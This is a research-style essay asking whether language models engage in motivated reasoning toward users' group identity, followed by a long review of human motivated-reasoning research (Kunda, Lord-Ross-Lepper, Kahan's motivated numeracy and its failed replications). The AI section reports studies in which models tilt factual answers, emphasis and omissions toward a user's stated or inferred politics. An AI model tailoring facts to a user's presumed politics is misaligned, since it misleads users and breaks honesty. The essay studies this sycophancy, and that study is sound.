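# Do language models reason toward the group identity of their users? Motivated reasoning in people and in models

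## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Motivated reasoning is thinking that is biased toward a conclusion the thinker wants to reach. Psychologists have studied it in people for decades, and some hold that membership in a group, such as a political party, is one reason people want a particular conclusion. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, change their answers to political and disputed questions when the user declares a group identity. This looks like motivated reasoning, but it is unclear how far the resemblance goes, because the identity belongs to the user and the model has no evident stake in the conclusion.

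For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues asked twelve models the same election questions almost every day during the presidential campaign. They sometimes asked a question alone and sometimes put a sentence such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am a Republican" before it. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how far apart the answers were. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, naming a party changed the answer more than other self-descriptions did, and "I am White" changed it least. One question was about the debate over healthcare before 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet began its answer to a self-declared Democrat with the Democrats' wish for wider access and affordability, and went on to Medicare for All. It began its answer to a self-declared Republican with Republican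 priorities, and went on to health savings accounts and tort reform.

Neither reply contains an obvious falsehood, but the order, the emphasis and some of the wording differ. Part of the measured distance is noise, since the same models' answers drifted a little from day to day even with an identical prompt.

"Identity-conditioned shift" is a neutral name for the change in a model's answer when only the user's stated or inferred identity changes. It matters most for contested claims, which are factual or evaluative claims on which political or social groups publicly disagree. The question is whether the shift ever results from directional motivated reasoning. The psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguished a directional goal, which is a wish to reach one particular conclusion, from an accuracy goal, which is a wish to reach the correct one, whatever it is. In directional motivated reasoning, a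 directional goal biases which beliefs and rules the reasoner recalls, builds and applies. A shift in a model's answer therefore counts only if something that works like a goal causes it during the reasoning.

### Whose identity

In research on people, the identity belongs to the reasoner. When a lifelong Democrat reads a study on gun control, one result fits their self-image and their friends' views better than the other. Psychologists call motivated reasoning "identity-protective cognition" when its goal is to keep a person's beliefs in line with those of their group.

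With a chatbot, the model does the reasoning, but the group identity is the user's. The model can receive that identity in several ways. The user may state it in the prompt. In *Framing the Narrative*, a 2026 study of ideological mimicry, the prompts include pairs of self-descriptions that match in race, age and schooling and differ only in the word "liberal" or "conservative". The identity can also be in a stored note about the user, called a memory. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, gave six models memories and asked them about the 2026 midterm elections while holding the search results fixed. A memory that the user was a Republican shifted the sources the models cited to the right.

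Sometimes users do not state their group identity. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) placed each of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots before a new question, so the only clues about the user were in the earlier conversation. The two models tested, versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3, leaned more conservative on politically charged factual questions when the earlier speaker was older. This design is closer to ordinary use but less controlled, because older and younger people differ in what they talk about as well as in how they talk.

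An assigned persona is an identity the model is told to adopt ("you are a conservative"), rather than one the user claims ("I am a conservative"). In one prompt from *Mind the (Belief) Gap* (2025), the model is told to assume it is a named character and to judge whether a claim is true or misinformation without "letting your political affiliation influence your judgment", meaning the character's affiliation. In *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), a physically disabled persona lowered scores on reasoning tests by 33% on average compared with an able-bodied one. But a model that reasons badly with a persona may be imitating how it expects the character to reason, which tells us little about how it treats a user.

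The distinction matters because some of the work on "motivated reasoning" in models first gives the model a persona. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) used ten models without personas to rerun four political studies of people. The models did not appear to reproduce the human pattern.

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence that a model's assigned persona and the user's identity have separate effects. The study varied both on policy questions. Assigning a persona changed a model's starting position but had limited effect on how far the user then moved it. The study also tested the user's identity separately from the user's stated opinion. Across thirteen models, a tendency to yield to one did not reliably predict a tendency to yield to the other. An experiment in which the user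 says "I'm a Republican and I think this tax is a mistake" therefore cannot show whether the model is responding to the user's identity or opinion.

### How a model learns to answer

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In the first, a training program feeds the model passages of text, and the model computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually follows a little more probable. Over trillions of words, the model learns a good deal about what different kinds of people write. To predict what follows "As a lifelong Republican, I think", for example, it has to learn what Republicans tend to write. The model therefore learns to associate group labels with opinions before anyone rates its answers.

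The second stage trains the model on whole answers. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers receive higher predicted ratings. An AI system working from written principles can replace the human raters. For mathematics and code, an automatic check can often replace them.

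Ratings reflect the tastes of the people who give them. Raters tend to like agreement, as both Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, and *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) note. Raters' tastes can also be partisan. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) built artificial Democratic and Republican feedback from real survey answers, choosing the 500 training questions on which the two parties' answers differed most, then trained models on that feedback.

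Sycophancy is a model's tendency to move toward the user's stated or presumed views at the expense of its best judgement. An experimenter can measure an identity-conditioned shift by changing one sentence of a prompt, but calling that shift sycophancy requires further evidence that the model had a better answer available and moved away from it.

A common source of evidence on this question is a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its final answer. This text can show the model considering the user's politics, or weighing the same study differently for different users. It can also leave out whatever drove the answer, and Törnberg and Schimmel warn that models' reports about themselves can diverge from the computations that produce their outputs.

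A probe gets behind the text. It is a small classifier trained to read information from a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt. Kearney and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers had a model write conversations with users of specified ages, genders and ethnicities, then trained probes that recovered those attributes from the activations with high accuracy. That shows the information is present in the model. Whether the model uses it when it answers is a separate matter, and a probe alone cannot settle it. (Some papers use "probe" for any test question put to a model; here it always means the classifier.)

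### Fact, value and policy

The answer to a question of fact does not depend on what anyone wants. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT one such question, "Did many illegal immigrants vote in the 2020 US presidential election?" They asked it at the end of conversations in which another AI system had played users of various political types. ChatGPT explicitly answered "no" in roughly 60 to 70% of its replies to the most conservative characters and in over 85% of its replies to centrists and liberals.

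If two answers to such a question contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but most shifts are milder. The hedged replies in this experiment typically mentioned "concerns" or "allegations" before reporting that investigators had found no evidence. Answers can also differ in what they leave out. In *Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs*, Lazovich told ChatGPT-3.5 the user's party and asked it to describe Donald Trump. The most favourable reply, written for a Republican, left out his two impeachments, while the least favourable, written for a Democrat, included them. These were the extremes of 200 replies, so they show how far the answers could diverge, not how far they usually did.

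Questions of value are about what is good or what matters more. For example, the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that researchers often give to models, has them agree or disagree with "An eye for an eye and a tooth for a tooth". There is no record to check the answer against. A model that agrees with this statement when talking to conservatives and disagrees with it when talking to progressives has made no factual error, but it has misled somebody if it presented each reply as its own settled view.

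Policy questions are about what someone should do, such as whether the government should spend more on protecting the environment. The answer depends on facts about what the spending would achieve and on values about what is worth paying for. Good advice can therefore differ between two people with different aims. If the model also gives them different estimates of what the spending would achieve, its factual claims have shifted along with its advice.

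Real questionnaires mix all of this together. In another item on the same test, a policy demand (corporations need regulation) is justified by a factual premise (they cannot be trusted to protect the environment voluntarily). A model that changes its answer may have changed its position on either part, and we can't tell which from the score.

### How far evidence should move a belief

To say that a shift is a bias, one needs a standard for how much an answer ought to move. Bayes' rule supplies it. The prior is the probability given to a claim before a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability after it. In odds form the rule is:

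posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a claim starts at odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and the evidence is six times more probable if the claim is true:

1/4 × 6 = 6/4, or odds of 3 to 2, a probability of 60%.

Someone who started at 4 to 1 and saw the same evidence would end at 24 to 1, or 96%. The two people would still disagree, though neither has reasoned badly. A directional goal would change the likelihood ratio rather than the starting odds, raising it when the evidence is welcome and lowering it when it is not.

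The user's identity can go into the formula like any other evidence. A user is about as likely to be a Republican whether or not many non-citizens voted in 2020, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the model's probability should not change. For other questions the ratio may be far from 1, and then the probability should change.

### Four explanations of the shift

Motivated reasoning is the explanation that assumes the most. Something in the model must work as a directional goal, and the user's identity must set the direction. The model would then recall different facts for a Republican than for a Democrat, or hold the same study to different standards, and so reach a different conclusion.

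In accommodation to an audience, the model changes its message but keeps the same estimate. People often do this too. Törnberg and Schimmel compare it to interviewer effects in surveys, where respondents adjust their answers to suit the interviewer. If models are doing this, evidence about their own estimates, such as results from a probe, should be the same whoever is asking.

A third possibility is inference from a group stereotype. According to Fu and colleagues, a model given only a label must hold a stereotype of the group, infer what stance the user would take, and then move toward it. This inference explains the direction of the shift but not why the model moves at all, so it must be combined with another explanation, most obviously accommodation. Fu and colleagues found that identity and stated opinion together generally moved models less than the sum of their separate effects. That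 fits a label serving as a stand-in for an opinion, since the label adds little once the user has stated the opinion. The same result would also occur if the model's answers were approaching the end of the response scale.

The most innocent explanation is that the model is obeying an implied instruction, which experimenters can easily give by accident. People usually mention a fact about themselves because they think it bears on the request. Fu and colleagues told the model in its system prompt (the standing instructions placed ahead of a conversation) that it was "providing an analysis for a user whose background is provided below". A human assistant could fairly take that as a request to tailor the analysis. Törnberg and Schimmel's preamble, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", could similarly be misread as a request for a conservative Republican's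 view.

Törnberg and Schimmel accept that instruction-following almost certainly contributes, but argue that it cannot be the whole explanation. When they asked models which answer the person asking wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic-leaning option 75% of the time with no preamble and 19% of the time after the conservative one. So the models were forming expectations about the asker even without anything resembling an instruction. Their other argument is weaker. The models that leaned furthest left without a preamble moved furthest right with one, and they take this as a sign of accommodation because a committed model should resist an instruction. But a model that obeyed an order to answer as a conservative would end up in the same place wherever it started, so the leftmost model would still move furthest.

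## Kunda's account of directional motivated reasoning and its evidence

Biased answers in people also have rival explanations. Early social psychologists assumed that people often believe things because they want to. In the 1970s critics replied that every experiment offered as proof had another explanation. Suppose a student who usually does well fails a test and blames bad luck. The student may be protecting their pride, but after a long run of good marks bad luck is also a sensible guess. Psychologists call an explanation "hot" if it relies on motives and "cold" if it relies only on what people already believed. By the 1980s some theorists thought that such experiments could never decide between the two.

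In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) blamed the stalemate partly on researchers' failure to ask how a wish could affect someone's reasoning. She proposed, in an account that resembled several others at the time, that motives affect which memories, beliefs and rules of inference a person uses, and that the person then reasons from those in the usual way.

### What counts as a motive

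Kunda defined a motive broadly, as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome" of a piece of reasoning. Such a motive need not involve a group, self-esteem or strong emotion. In the experiments she reviewed, people wanted a future date to be pleasant, a rival to be bad at history, or a tedious task to be short. She set aside how the mind represents a motive, calling it a "thorny issue", so her definition doesn't specify what a system must contain to have one.

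Three years earlier, *Hot Cognition* (Thagard and Kunda, 1987) described Motiv-PI, a program that simulates the reasoning of an imaginary woman called Sandra. The program stores facts about her, such as that she drinks coffee, and an explicit list of her motives, such as being healthy and being rich. Each motive has a priority, which is how much it would matter to her on reflection, and an activation, which is how strongly it is affecting her now. Health has a priority of 0.9 and an activation of 0.4, while wealth has a priority of 0.7 and an activation of 0.8.

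When the program receives examples of women who drink coffee and have fibrocystic disease, a breast condition, it first works out what generalising from them would mean for Sandra. Illness conflicts with her motive to be healthy, so the program tries to show that she does not drink coffee. If that fails, it searches its memory for coffee drinkers without the disease and requires more cases before it generalises. When a conclusion is welcome, it searches for supporting cases and requires fewer of them. The program still accepts an unwelcome conclusion if there is enough evidence, but it then lowers the priority of Sandra's health, as if illness were less bad.

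Thagard and Kunda put the motives into the program by hand, and they acknowledged that they had no direct evidence that people raise their standards of proof in this way. But the program shows that the mechanism can run without feelings, using only a stored goal that redirects the search and moves the threshold.

### From a wish to a conclusion

Kunda gave the example of people who want to believe that they will succeed academically. This directional goal biases their search of memory, so they recall more of their past successes than their failures. They may then combine these memories with general knowledge to form new beliefs, such as a theory about why their sort of personality suits academic work. The goal can also affect which rules of inference they apply, including how large a sample they require as evidence. They use all this to build a justification that they think would persuade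 a "dispassionate observer", and they accept the conclusion only if they can find enough evidence to support it.

The evidence on rules of inference includes an experiment by Ginossar and Trope (1987) that used a well-known puzzle about a taxi. Participants read that a witness to a hit-and-run accident said the taxi was green. They also learned how reliable the witness was and how common green taxis were. Most people ignore how common the taxis are, but participants asked to answer as the green taxi company's lawyer took it into account. When green taxis were rare, they thought it much less likely that the taxi was green. They may have looked for a rule that would help their client, but Kunda admitted that they might simply have thought harder. They were also only playing a part, so it is unclear how much they wanted the taxi not to be green.

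Kunda took the phrase "illusion of objectivity" from Pyszczynski and Greenberg to describe how directional motivated reasoning seems to the person doing it. The person has evidence and an argument, which may both be respectable, but doesn't notice having recalled only part of what they know. Nor do they notice that if they had wanted the opposite conclusion, they might have recalled other things and justified that conclusion instead.

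The need for a justification also limits the bias, because people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". Several experiments had found that people like someone more when they expect to date or work with them. Omoto and Borgida (1988) tested this with white men who expected to date a white woman but knew little about her beyond her taste in things like food and colours. The men liked her no more than participants who expected only a brief meeting did. Kunda's interpretation is that the men had no information they could use to justify liking her more.

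When people do shift their attitudes, they often shift only partly. In one experiment, people who had just endorsed a law limiting free speech opposed the law less than a control group did, but they still opposed it. Kunda inferred that such people retrieve a biased selection of their existing beliefs. This evidence is indirect because, as she conceded, a compromise between wanting a new attitude and wanting to keep the old one could produce the same result.

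### When wanting to be right helps

People with an accuracy goal also select among beliefs and rules, but they select the ones they consider most appropriate. To create such a goal, experimenters make a mistake more serious without making any particular answer more attractive, for example by telling participants that they will have to justify their judgement or that it will affect somebody's life. In experiments by Kruglanski and Freund, participants with an accuracy goal relied less on first impressions, on ethnic stereotypes when they judged essays, and on an initial number when they estimated probabilities. Philip Tetlock found that having to justify a judgement helped only when people knew about it before they saw the evidence.

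Trying harder does not help people who know no better method or do not see that their usual one is faulty. For example, warnings do not eliminate hindsight bias, the belief that whatever happened was bound to happen. Asking people to explain how things might have turned out differently does reduce it.

People often want to be right and also want a particular answer. Kunda suspected that wanting to be right would often make the bias worse, because someone who thinks harder can build a better case for what they already wanted to believe. In a study by Berscheid and colleagues, participants watched a recorded discussion among three people, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to that person and remembered more about them, but also rated them more favourably. Close attention therefore did not remove the bias, and Kunda said nobody had seriously tested whether it made the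 bias worse.

Later evidence only partly supports her suggestion. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, cite experiments in which incentives or reminders to be accurate somewhat reduced motivated reasoning. They also describe some studies in which better reasoners were less biased and others in which better reasoners used their skill to defend what they already thought.

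### Four experiments and the cold explanation

The best-known experiment in this field is also one whose results are easiest to explain without motives. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) selected 48 Stanford students, half firmly for capital punishment and half firmly against. Every student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states, and the experimenters varied which method went with which finding. The students saw each study's result first, then its methods, some criticisms and the replies to them.

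Students rated how well each study had been conducted on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty gave the study that favoured deterrence an average of 1.5 and the opposing study −1.6, while opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. The students made technical-sounding complaints, such as that the sample was too small or that the researchers had not controlled for something important. By the end, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents reported moving 1.7 points further against it.

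The timing of the students' resistance fits Kunda's account especially well. When they had seen only a study's result, both groups shifted their views toward it. They began to resist unwelcome findings only after they had seen the methods and criticisms. Kunda concluded that people will refute undesirable evidence if they can and will otherwise believe it.

The cold explanation is that each group found one of the studies less plausible. Someone with good reason to think the death penalty deters murder has some reason to doubt a study that finds the opposite. Kunda accepted that the experiment could not rule out this explanation. The finding that both sides became more extreme has a further weakness because it depends on the students' own reports of how far they had moved. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found substantial bias in how people rated the evidence and polarisation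 in reported changes of attitude to capital punishment. But replications that compared people's stated positions before and after reading have found little or no polarisation. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao concluded that genuine polarisation occurs, but infrequently.

In a 1987 study of caffeine, Kunda tried to separate the effect of motivation from that of prior beliefs. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but consumption made no difference among men. If heavy consumers in general thought caffeine harmless, the men who consumed a lot should have been sceptical too. The difference among women also disappeared when the article described the health problems as mild. Without a motive, these results could be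 explained only if women who drink a lot of coffee held a special belief about caffeine and serious illness in women. That is possible, since nobody assigned them to drink coffee, but not very likely.

Two later experiments tested how people resist such articles. Sherman and Kunda (1989) asked readers to list the strengths of a study about caffeine and disease. Readers with a reason to dislike its conclusion listed fewer strengths and rated the methods as less sound, although they still recognised that some parts were stronger than others. *Motivated Thinking* (Molden and Higgins) describes a similar experiment by Liberman and Chaiken, in which the women with most to fear from the findings put the most effort into looking for flaws and found the most.

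Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong (1990) examined memory search more directly. They led some people to believe that introversion brings success and others to believe that extraversion does, then asked them to recall times when they had behaved in either way. The first group was more likely to begin with introverted memories and produced more of them. In a second experiment, the equivalent group was also faster to produce introverted memories and slower to produce extraverted ones. People's views of themselves did not change completely, however. In a related experiment with people selected as introverts or extraverts, the extraverts always rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts did.

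People might list flattering memories to look good, but this doesn't easily explain the difference in speed. A cold explanation is still possible, because a student who is doing well and learns that introverts tend to do well gains a little evidence of being an introvert. The experiment is good evidence that people searched their memories selectively, and somewhat weaker evidence that a wish caused them to do so.

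Prior beliefs are a much less plausible explanation for the results of Klein and Kunda (1989). Their participants expected to play a history quiz as a man's partner or opponent, and all of them saw him answer a sample of questions perfectly. Those who expected to be his partner rated his history ability higher. Those who expected to play against him still rated him above average, but they thought that the average student was better at the quiz and that luck mattered more, both of which make a perfect score less impressive. Chance decided who expected to play against him, and learning that a man will be your opponent tells you nothing about how much history he knows, so a difference in prior beliefs can't explain the result.

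Kunda had weaker evidence for another claim, that people invent theories in which their own traits lead to success. The supporting studies compared people who already had different traits, and whose beliefs might have differed for reasons other than motivation. In *A New Look at Motivated Inference* (1995), Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman threatened people's self-esteem experimentally. Participants produced self-serving theories only when their self-esteem was threatened.

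### Arousal

Kunda also relied on research into cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they have freely done something that conflicts with their beliefs or makes them look foolish. They often relieve it by changing the belief. In an experiment by Cooper, Zanna and Taves, a tranquilliser prevented this change. Zanna and Cooper found that the change was smaller when people could attribute their agitation to something else, such as a pill. Neither result should have occurred if people were just calmly inferring their attitudes from their actions.

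An experiment by Gollwitzer, Earle and Stephan (1982), which Molden and Higgins describe, applies the same idea to the student who blames bad luck. Participants took an intelligence test, rode an exercise bicycle hard, and learned one, five or nine minutes later whether they had passed or failed the test. After one minute they were still aroused but knew that the exercise was the reason, and after nine minutes they had calmed down. At both delays they showed only a slight tendency to credit success to ability and failure to luck. The tendency was strong after five minutes, when they were still aroused but no longer connected it with the exercise. People's expectations about their own intelligence would have been much the same at every delay, so those expectations cannot explain why the bias varied.

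Kunda did not think that motivated reasoning requires bodily arousal. If it did, language models could not do it. She treated arousal as a cue from which people infer that something worries them, and suggested that other cues could serve instead. Someone who has just learned that they have a deadly disease, for example, does not need a racing heart to know that there is cause for concern. The only experiment she could cite on other cues, by Pittman (1975), gave mixed results, so she had little evidence for this part of her theory.

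### How much work the motive does

Kunda also considered the possibility that a wish only leads people to ask a slanted question, such as "Am I extraverted?", and that ordinary thinking then produces the biased answer. When people test an idea, they tend to look for cases that fit it. Sanitioso (1989) found that people asked whether they were extraverted recalled more extraverted things about themselves than people asked whether they were introverted. The first group also judged themselves to be more extraverted, though nobody had given them a reason to want to be.

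In a 1984 study consistent with this account, Lord, Lepper and Preston found that telling people to be objective when they judged research on a subject they cared about made no difference to their bias. The bias disappeared when the researchers asked people how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite. Kunda left open whether people fail to notice that they favour confirming evidence, or notice and think it reasonable.

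In the strongest form of this explanation, wishes and expectations work in the same way, which Kunda said would remove the motivational "engine" from the process. She also considered that motivation might do more. A person who dislikes a finding might ask one hostile question after another, about the method, then the researcher's competence, then the size of the effect, until one succeeded. She could not determine from the experiments available in 1990 which account was right.

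Kunda nevertheless thought the case for directional motivated reasoning was strong. Critics had preferred purely cognitive explanations as simpler, because psychologists already knew that beliefs affect judgement but had no independent evidence that motives do. She argued that once the arousal experiments supplied that evidence, the motivational explanation became simpler, because one motive could account for many results that otherwise each needed a separate assumption. She was more cautious about the mechanism, writing that the case for biased retrieval and construction of beliefs was "by no means ironclad".

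### Later verdicts

Thirty-five years later, Hutmacher and colleagues came to a similar view. They found that researchers had replicated the basic effect many times with different topics and designs, and wrote, "Quite undoubtedly, motivated reasoning is a thing." But they considered its causes and underlying processes unsettled.

Later research has given the least support to the memory search at the centre of Kunda's theory. A 1999 meta-analysis found that people remember information better when it suits their preferences, but the effect was small and varied greatly between studies. The findings are also hard to interpret, because almost any pattern of recall can be read as motivated reasoning. A loyal voter, for example, might forget a politician's scandal or remember it in detail in order to excuse it. However, most of this research tested memory for material people had been given to read,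 whereas Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong had asked people about their own lives.

Hutmacher and colleagues regard biased evaluation of new information as the clearest evidence of directional motivated reasoning. There are two competing explanations for this bias, though both could be right. In Kunda's, wanting a conclusion changes how people reason, such as which statistical rule they apply. In the other, associated with Peter Ditto, it changes how much they reason, so that they accept good news quickly and examine bad news at length. Molden and Higgins report that people in Ditto's experiments spent longer on unfavourable evidence and thought of more reasons why it might be unreliable. When a second task occupied them, they were much less critical of that evidence.

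Prior beliefs are still hard to separate from wishes, since people usually expect what they hope for. Celniker and Ditto (2024) measured the two separately. Participants said whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, then judged the methods of an invented study of that policy, some without knowing its results. Beliefs and wishes both contributed to the bias. Hutmacher and colleagues call this a first step, because people's wishes may cause their beliefs, or the reverse. The problem is greatest in research on partisans, whose loyalties come with many beliefs about the facts.

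### Five marks to look for in a model

The human research suggests five things that a test on language models could look for.

1. A directional shift. The conclusion should move toward what the reasoner wants, and move the other way when the wish is reversed. Kunda criticised experiments on persuasion that gave everyone an unwelcome message, because they could not detect this. An experimenter has to give the same evidence to reasoners with opposite goals, or opposite evidence to reasoners with the same goal.

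2. Constraint by evidence. The shift should be small where the facts are clear and larger where they leave room for argument. Klein and Kunda's participants played down their opponent's perfect score but did not call him ignorant. A model that affirmed anything at all for the right user would be doing something cruder than motivated reasoning.

3. Selective search or scrutiny. The reasoner should recall different facts, or find more fault with an unwelcome study than with a welcome one that used the same methods. In a model this might appear in the flaws it lists when an experimenter reverses a study's result and changes nothing else.

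4. Unawareness of the bias. The reasoner should take the conclusion to be objective. This is the least well-supported mark in people, because Kunda mostly inferred it. It still helps to separate motivated reasoning from accommodation to an audience, in which the model's own estimate does not move.

5. Dependence on a manipulated motive. The bias should appear or disappear when an experimenter changes what the reasoner wants and leaves its information alone.

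Sanitioso's slanted questions produced a directional shift and a selective search without any evident motive, so a model could also show both without one. The best way to test whether a motive is responsible is to manipulate it, which is hard to do with a model. Klein and Kunda could turn a partner into an opponent without revealing anything about how much history he knew. But changing "I am a Democrat" to "I am a Republican" gives the model new information about what the user probably believes and wants to hear, whether or not it also gives the model a goal.

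## Group identity as a motive in human belief, and the rival explanation by prior beliefs

In most of the experiments Kunda reviewed, people had a personal reason to prefer one answer, such as wanting their quiz partner to be good at history or their coffee to be harmless. Political disputes are different, because few people gain anything personally if gun laws turn out to reduce crime. To apply Kunda's account to politics, researchers had to explain where the directional goal would come from.

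Charles Taber and Milton Lodge looked for the source of motivated reasoning in people's feelings about political issues. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), they had students read arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action and rate the strength of each. Although asked to be even-handed, the students rated the arguments for their own side as stronger. They also spent longer on opposing arguments and thought of more objections to them. When they could choose what to read and knew only which organisation had supplied each argument, they tended to pick organisations on their own side. These tendencies were generally strongest in students who knew a lot about politics or held strong views.

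Taber and Lodge thought that a political idea makes a person feel liking or dislike before they start to reason about it, and that this feeling steers the reasoning. The students in their experiment showed the selective scrutiny that Kunda's account predicts. But a student who favours gun control both wants the arguments for it to be good and believes that they are, and the experiment could not separate the effects of the desire from those of the belief. It also could not show whether the student's view came from a group.

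### Why it can pay to agree with the group

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, made group identity central to his account of motivated reasoning. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) begin *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* by noting that people rarely divide along political lines over facts. Americans don't divide this way over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example. But people's positions on a few facts, such as whether human activity is warming the planet, have become signs of which side they are on.

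Suppose someone whose friends and colleagues all reject the claim about warming is weighing the evidence for it. If they wrongly reject the claim, their mistake won't affect the climate, because one person's vote and shopping have too little influence. But they may lose their friends' trust, and perhaps even work, by accepting it. They therefore have an incentive to read the evidence in whatever way keeps them in agreement with the group.

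For this reason Kahan and colleagues object to calling such reasoning irrational. They borrow the term "expressive rationality" for reasoning that serves a person's interest in showing commitment to a group. The harm comes when everybody reasons like this, because a society fails to agree on facts it needs to protect itself. No individual can fix that by changing their own mind, and anyone who tries still faces the social consequences.

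The argument works best for beliefs that nobody has to act on alone. It is less convincing for the HPV vaccine, one of the paper's opening examples, because a parent who is wrong about a vaccine puts their own child at risk. The argument also shows only that people benefit from expressing their group's belief, which they could do without holding it.

Even if a belief benefits the person who holds it, the benefit may not have caused the belief. Kahan himself warned about this in an essay that the journalist Chris Mooney republished as *What is Motivated Reasoning?* He wrote that unless researchers identify a particular goal and the mental process through which it works, the explanation is circular, because the only evidence that a person holds a belief for its usefulness is that the belief is useful. His example of a group goal influencing perception was a 1950s experiment in which students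 from two colleges watched a film of a football game between their teams. They were more likely to see a referee's decision as correct when it favoured their own college.

### One table with two sets of labels

Kahan and colleagues tested their account against a more familiar one, in which people disagree about scientific facts because they don't understand the science or rely on quick intuitions. They used nine word problems to measure the numeracy of 1,111 American adults, meaning their ability and inclination to reason with numbers. More numerate people should disagree less if poor understanding causes the disagreement. But they may disagree more if people are protecting their place in a group, because they have just as much reason to do so and are better able to.

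Each participant then saw a small table of results from an invented study. Some read about a trial of a new skin cream. Big Think's *The Smarter We Are, the Dumber About the Facts We Can Be* reprinted the numbers from one version:

| Group | Improved | Worsened |
|---|---|---|
| Treated with the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Untreated | 107 | 21 |

The participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who didn't. Most people look along the top row, see that 223 is far more than 75, and conclude that the cream works. Others look down the first column and see that 223 is more than 107. To answer correctly, they need the recovery rate in each group:

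With the cream: 223 / (223 + 75) = 223/298 = 74.8%

Without the cream: 107 / (107 + 21) = 107/128 = 83.6%

The recovery rate was almost nine percentage points higher among patients who didn't use the cream. If the cream had done nothing, about 249 of the 298 patients who used it would have recovered (83.6%, the rate without the cream), but only 223 did. The top row alone is misleading because most rashes cleared up anyway, and the first column alone is misleading because more than twice as many patients used the cream as went without it.

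Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer. For other participants, they kept the same numbers but swapped the column headings, which made the cream look harmful at first glance. In that version, 25.2% of the patients who used the cream improved, compared with 16.4% of those who did not, so the cream helped.

The remaining participants saw the same four numbers, presented as results from a study of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The rows were now cities with and without a ban, and the columns were cities where crime had fallen and cities where it had risen. When 223 was the number of cities with a ban where crime had fallen, participants who used the shortcuts would conclude that the ban worked, while the correct calculation showed the opposite. Liberal Democrats could accept the shortcut answer, while conservative Republicans had a reason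 to check it, though checking would help only those who could work out the proportions. Swapping the headings gave liberal Democrats the reason to check instead.

Most participants (59%) gave the wrong answer. When the problem was about a skin cream, liberals and conservatives did about equally well and numeracy helped, although only the most numerate tenth did really well, with 75% of them correct. When it was about a gun ban, that group's figure fell to 57%, and politics made a difference. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much more likely partisans were to answer correctly if they would welcome the correct answer than if they would not. The gap was 25 percentage points among people who had solved three of the nine numeracy problems and 45 points among those who had solved seven.

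The gap grew because numeracy helped people mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. In that case, highly numerate conservatives were 21 percentage points more likely to find it than less numerate ones, and for liberals the difference was 32 points. When the correct answer went against their politics, the differences were 3 and 11 points, too small to distinguish from chance. This pattern also makes it unlikely that people were just choosing their party's answer without reading the table. If they had been, the less numerate would have done as well as the highly numerate whenever their party's answer was correct.

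Kahan and colleagues called the general idea "motivated numeracy". Their evidence that numeracy widens the gap was not very precise. The gap grew from 25 points at lower numeracy to 45 at higher numeracy, but the margin of error on that 20-point increase was 16 points either way.

Kahan and colleagues also found an effect they had not predicted. Whatever their politics, people were about 26 points more likely to find the right answer when the data linked the ban to more crime. The researchers suggested that many people on both sides expected a gun ban to be ineffective, and so looked harder at numbers that seemed to show it working. This explanation relies on prior beliefs rather than a motive to protect group identity.

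### Replications

Other researchers have mostly failed to find that numeracy makes partisans more biased. In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (2017), Ballarini and Sloman found a general political bias, but it was no stronger in numerate people. Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, soon replied with *Key Insight* (2017), a post on its website that used their paper as an example of how not to evaluate a replication. Kahan and Ellen Peters also argued that some of the failures came from small samples of people who were easy to recruit, which might not include enough typical partisans.

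Larger studies have not found the effect either. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, tested 3,000 participants and found no general interaction between ideology and numeracy. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, gave the gun and skin-cream problems to 1,000 Americans and also found no sign that numeracy amplified the effect of political identity.

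Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) answered the complaint about samples most directly, in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the American population, after one of the original researchers confirmed that it was representative enough. They kept the original numbers but attached them to one of five issues: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation. Numeracy helped people find the correct answer by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics.

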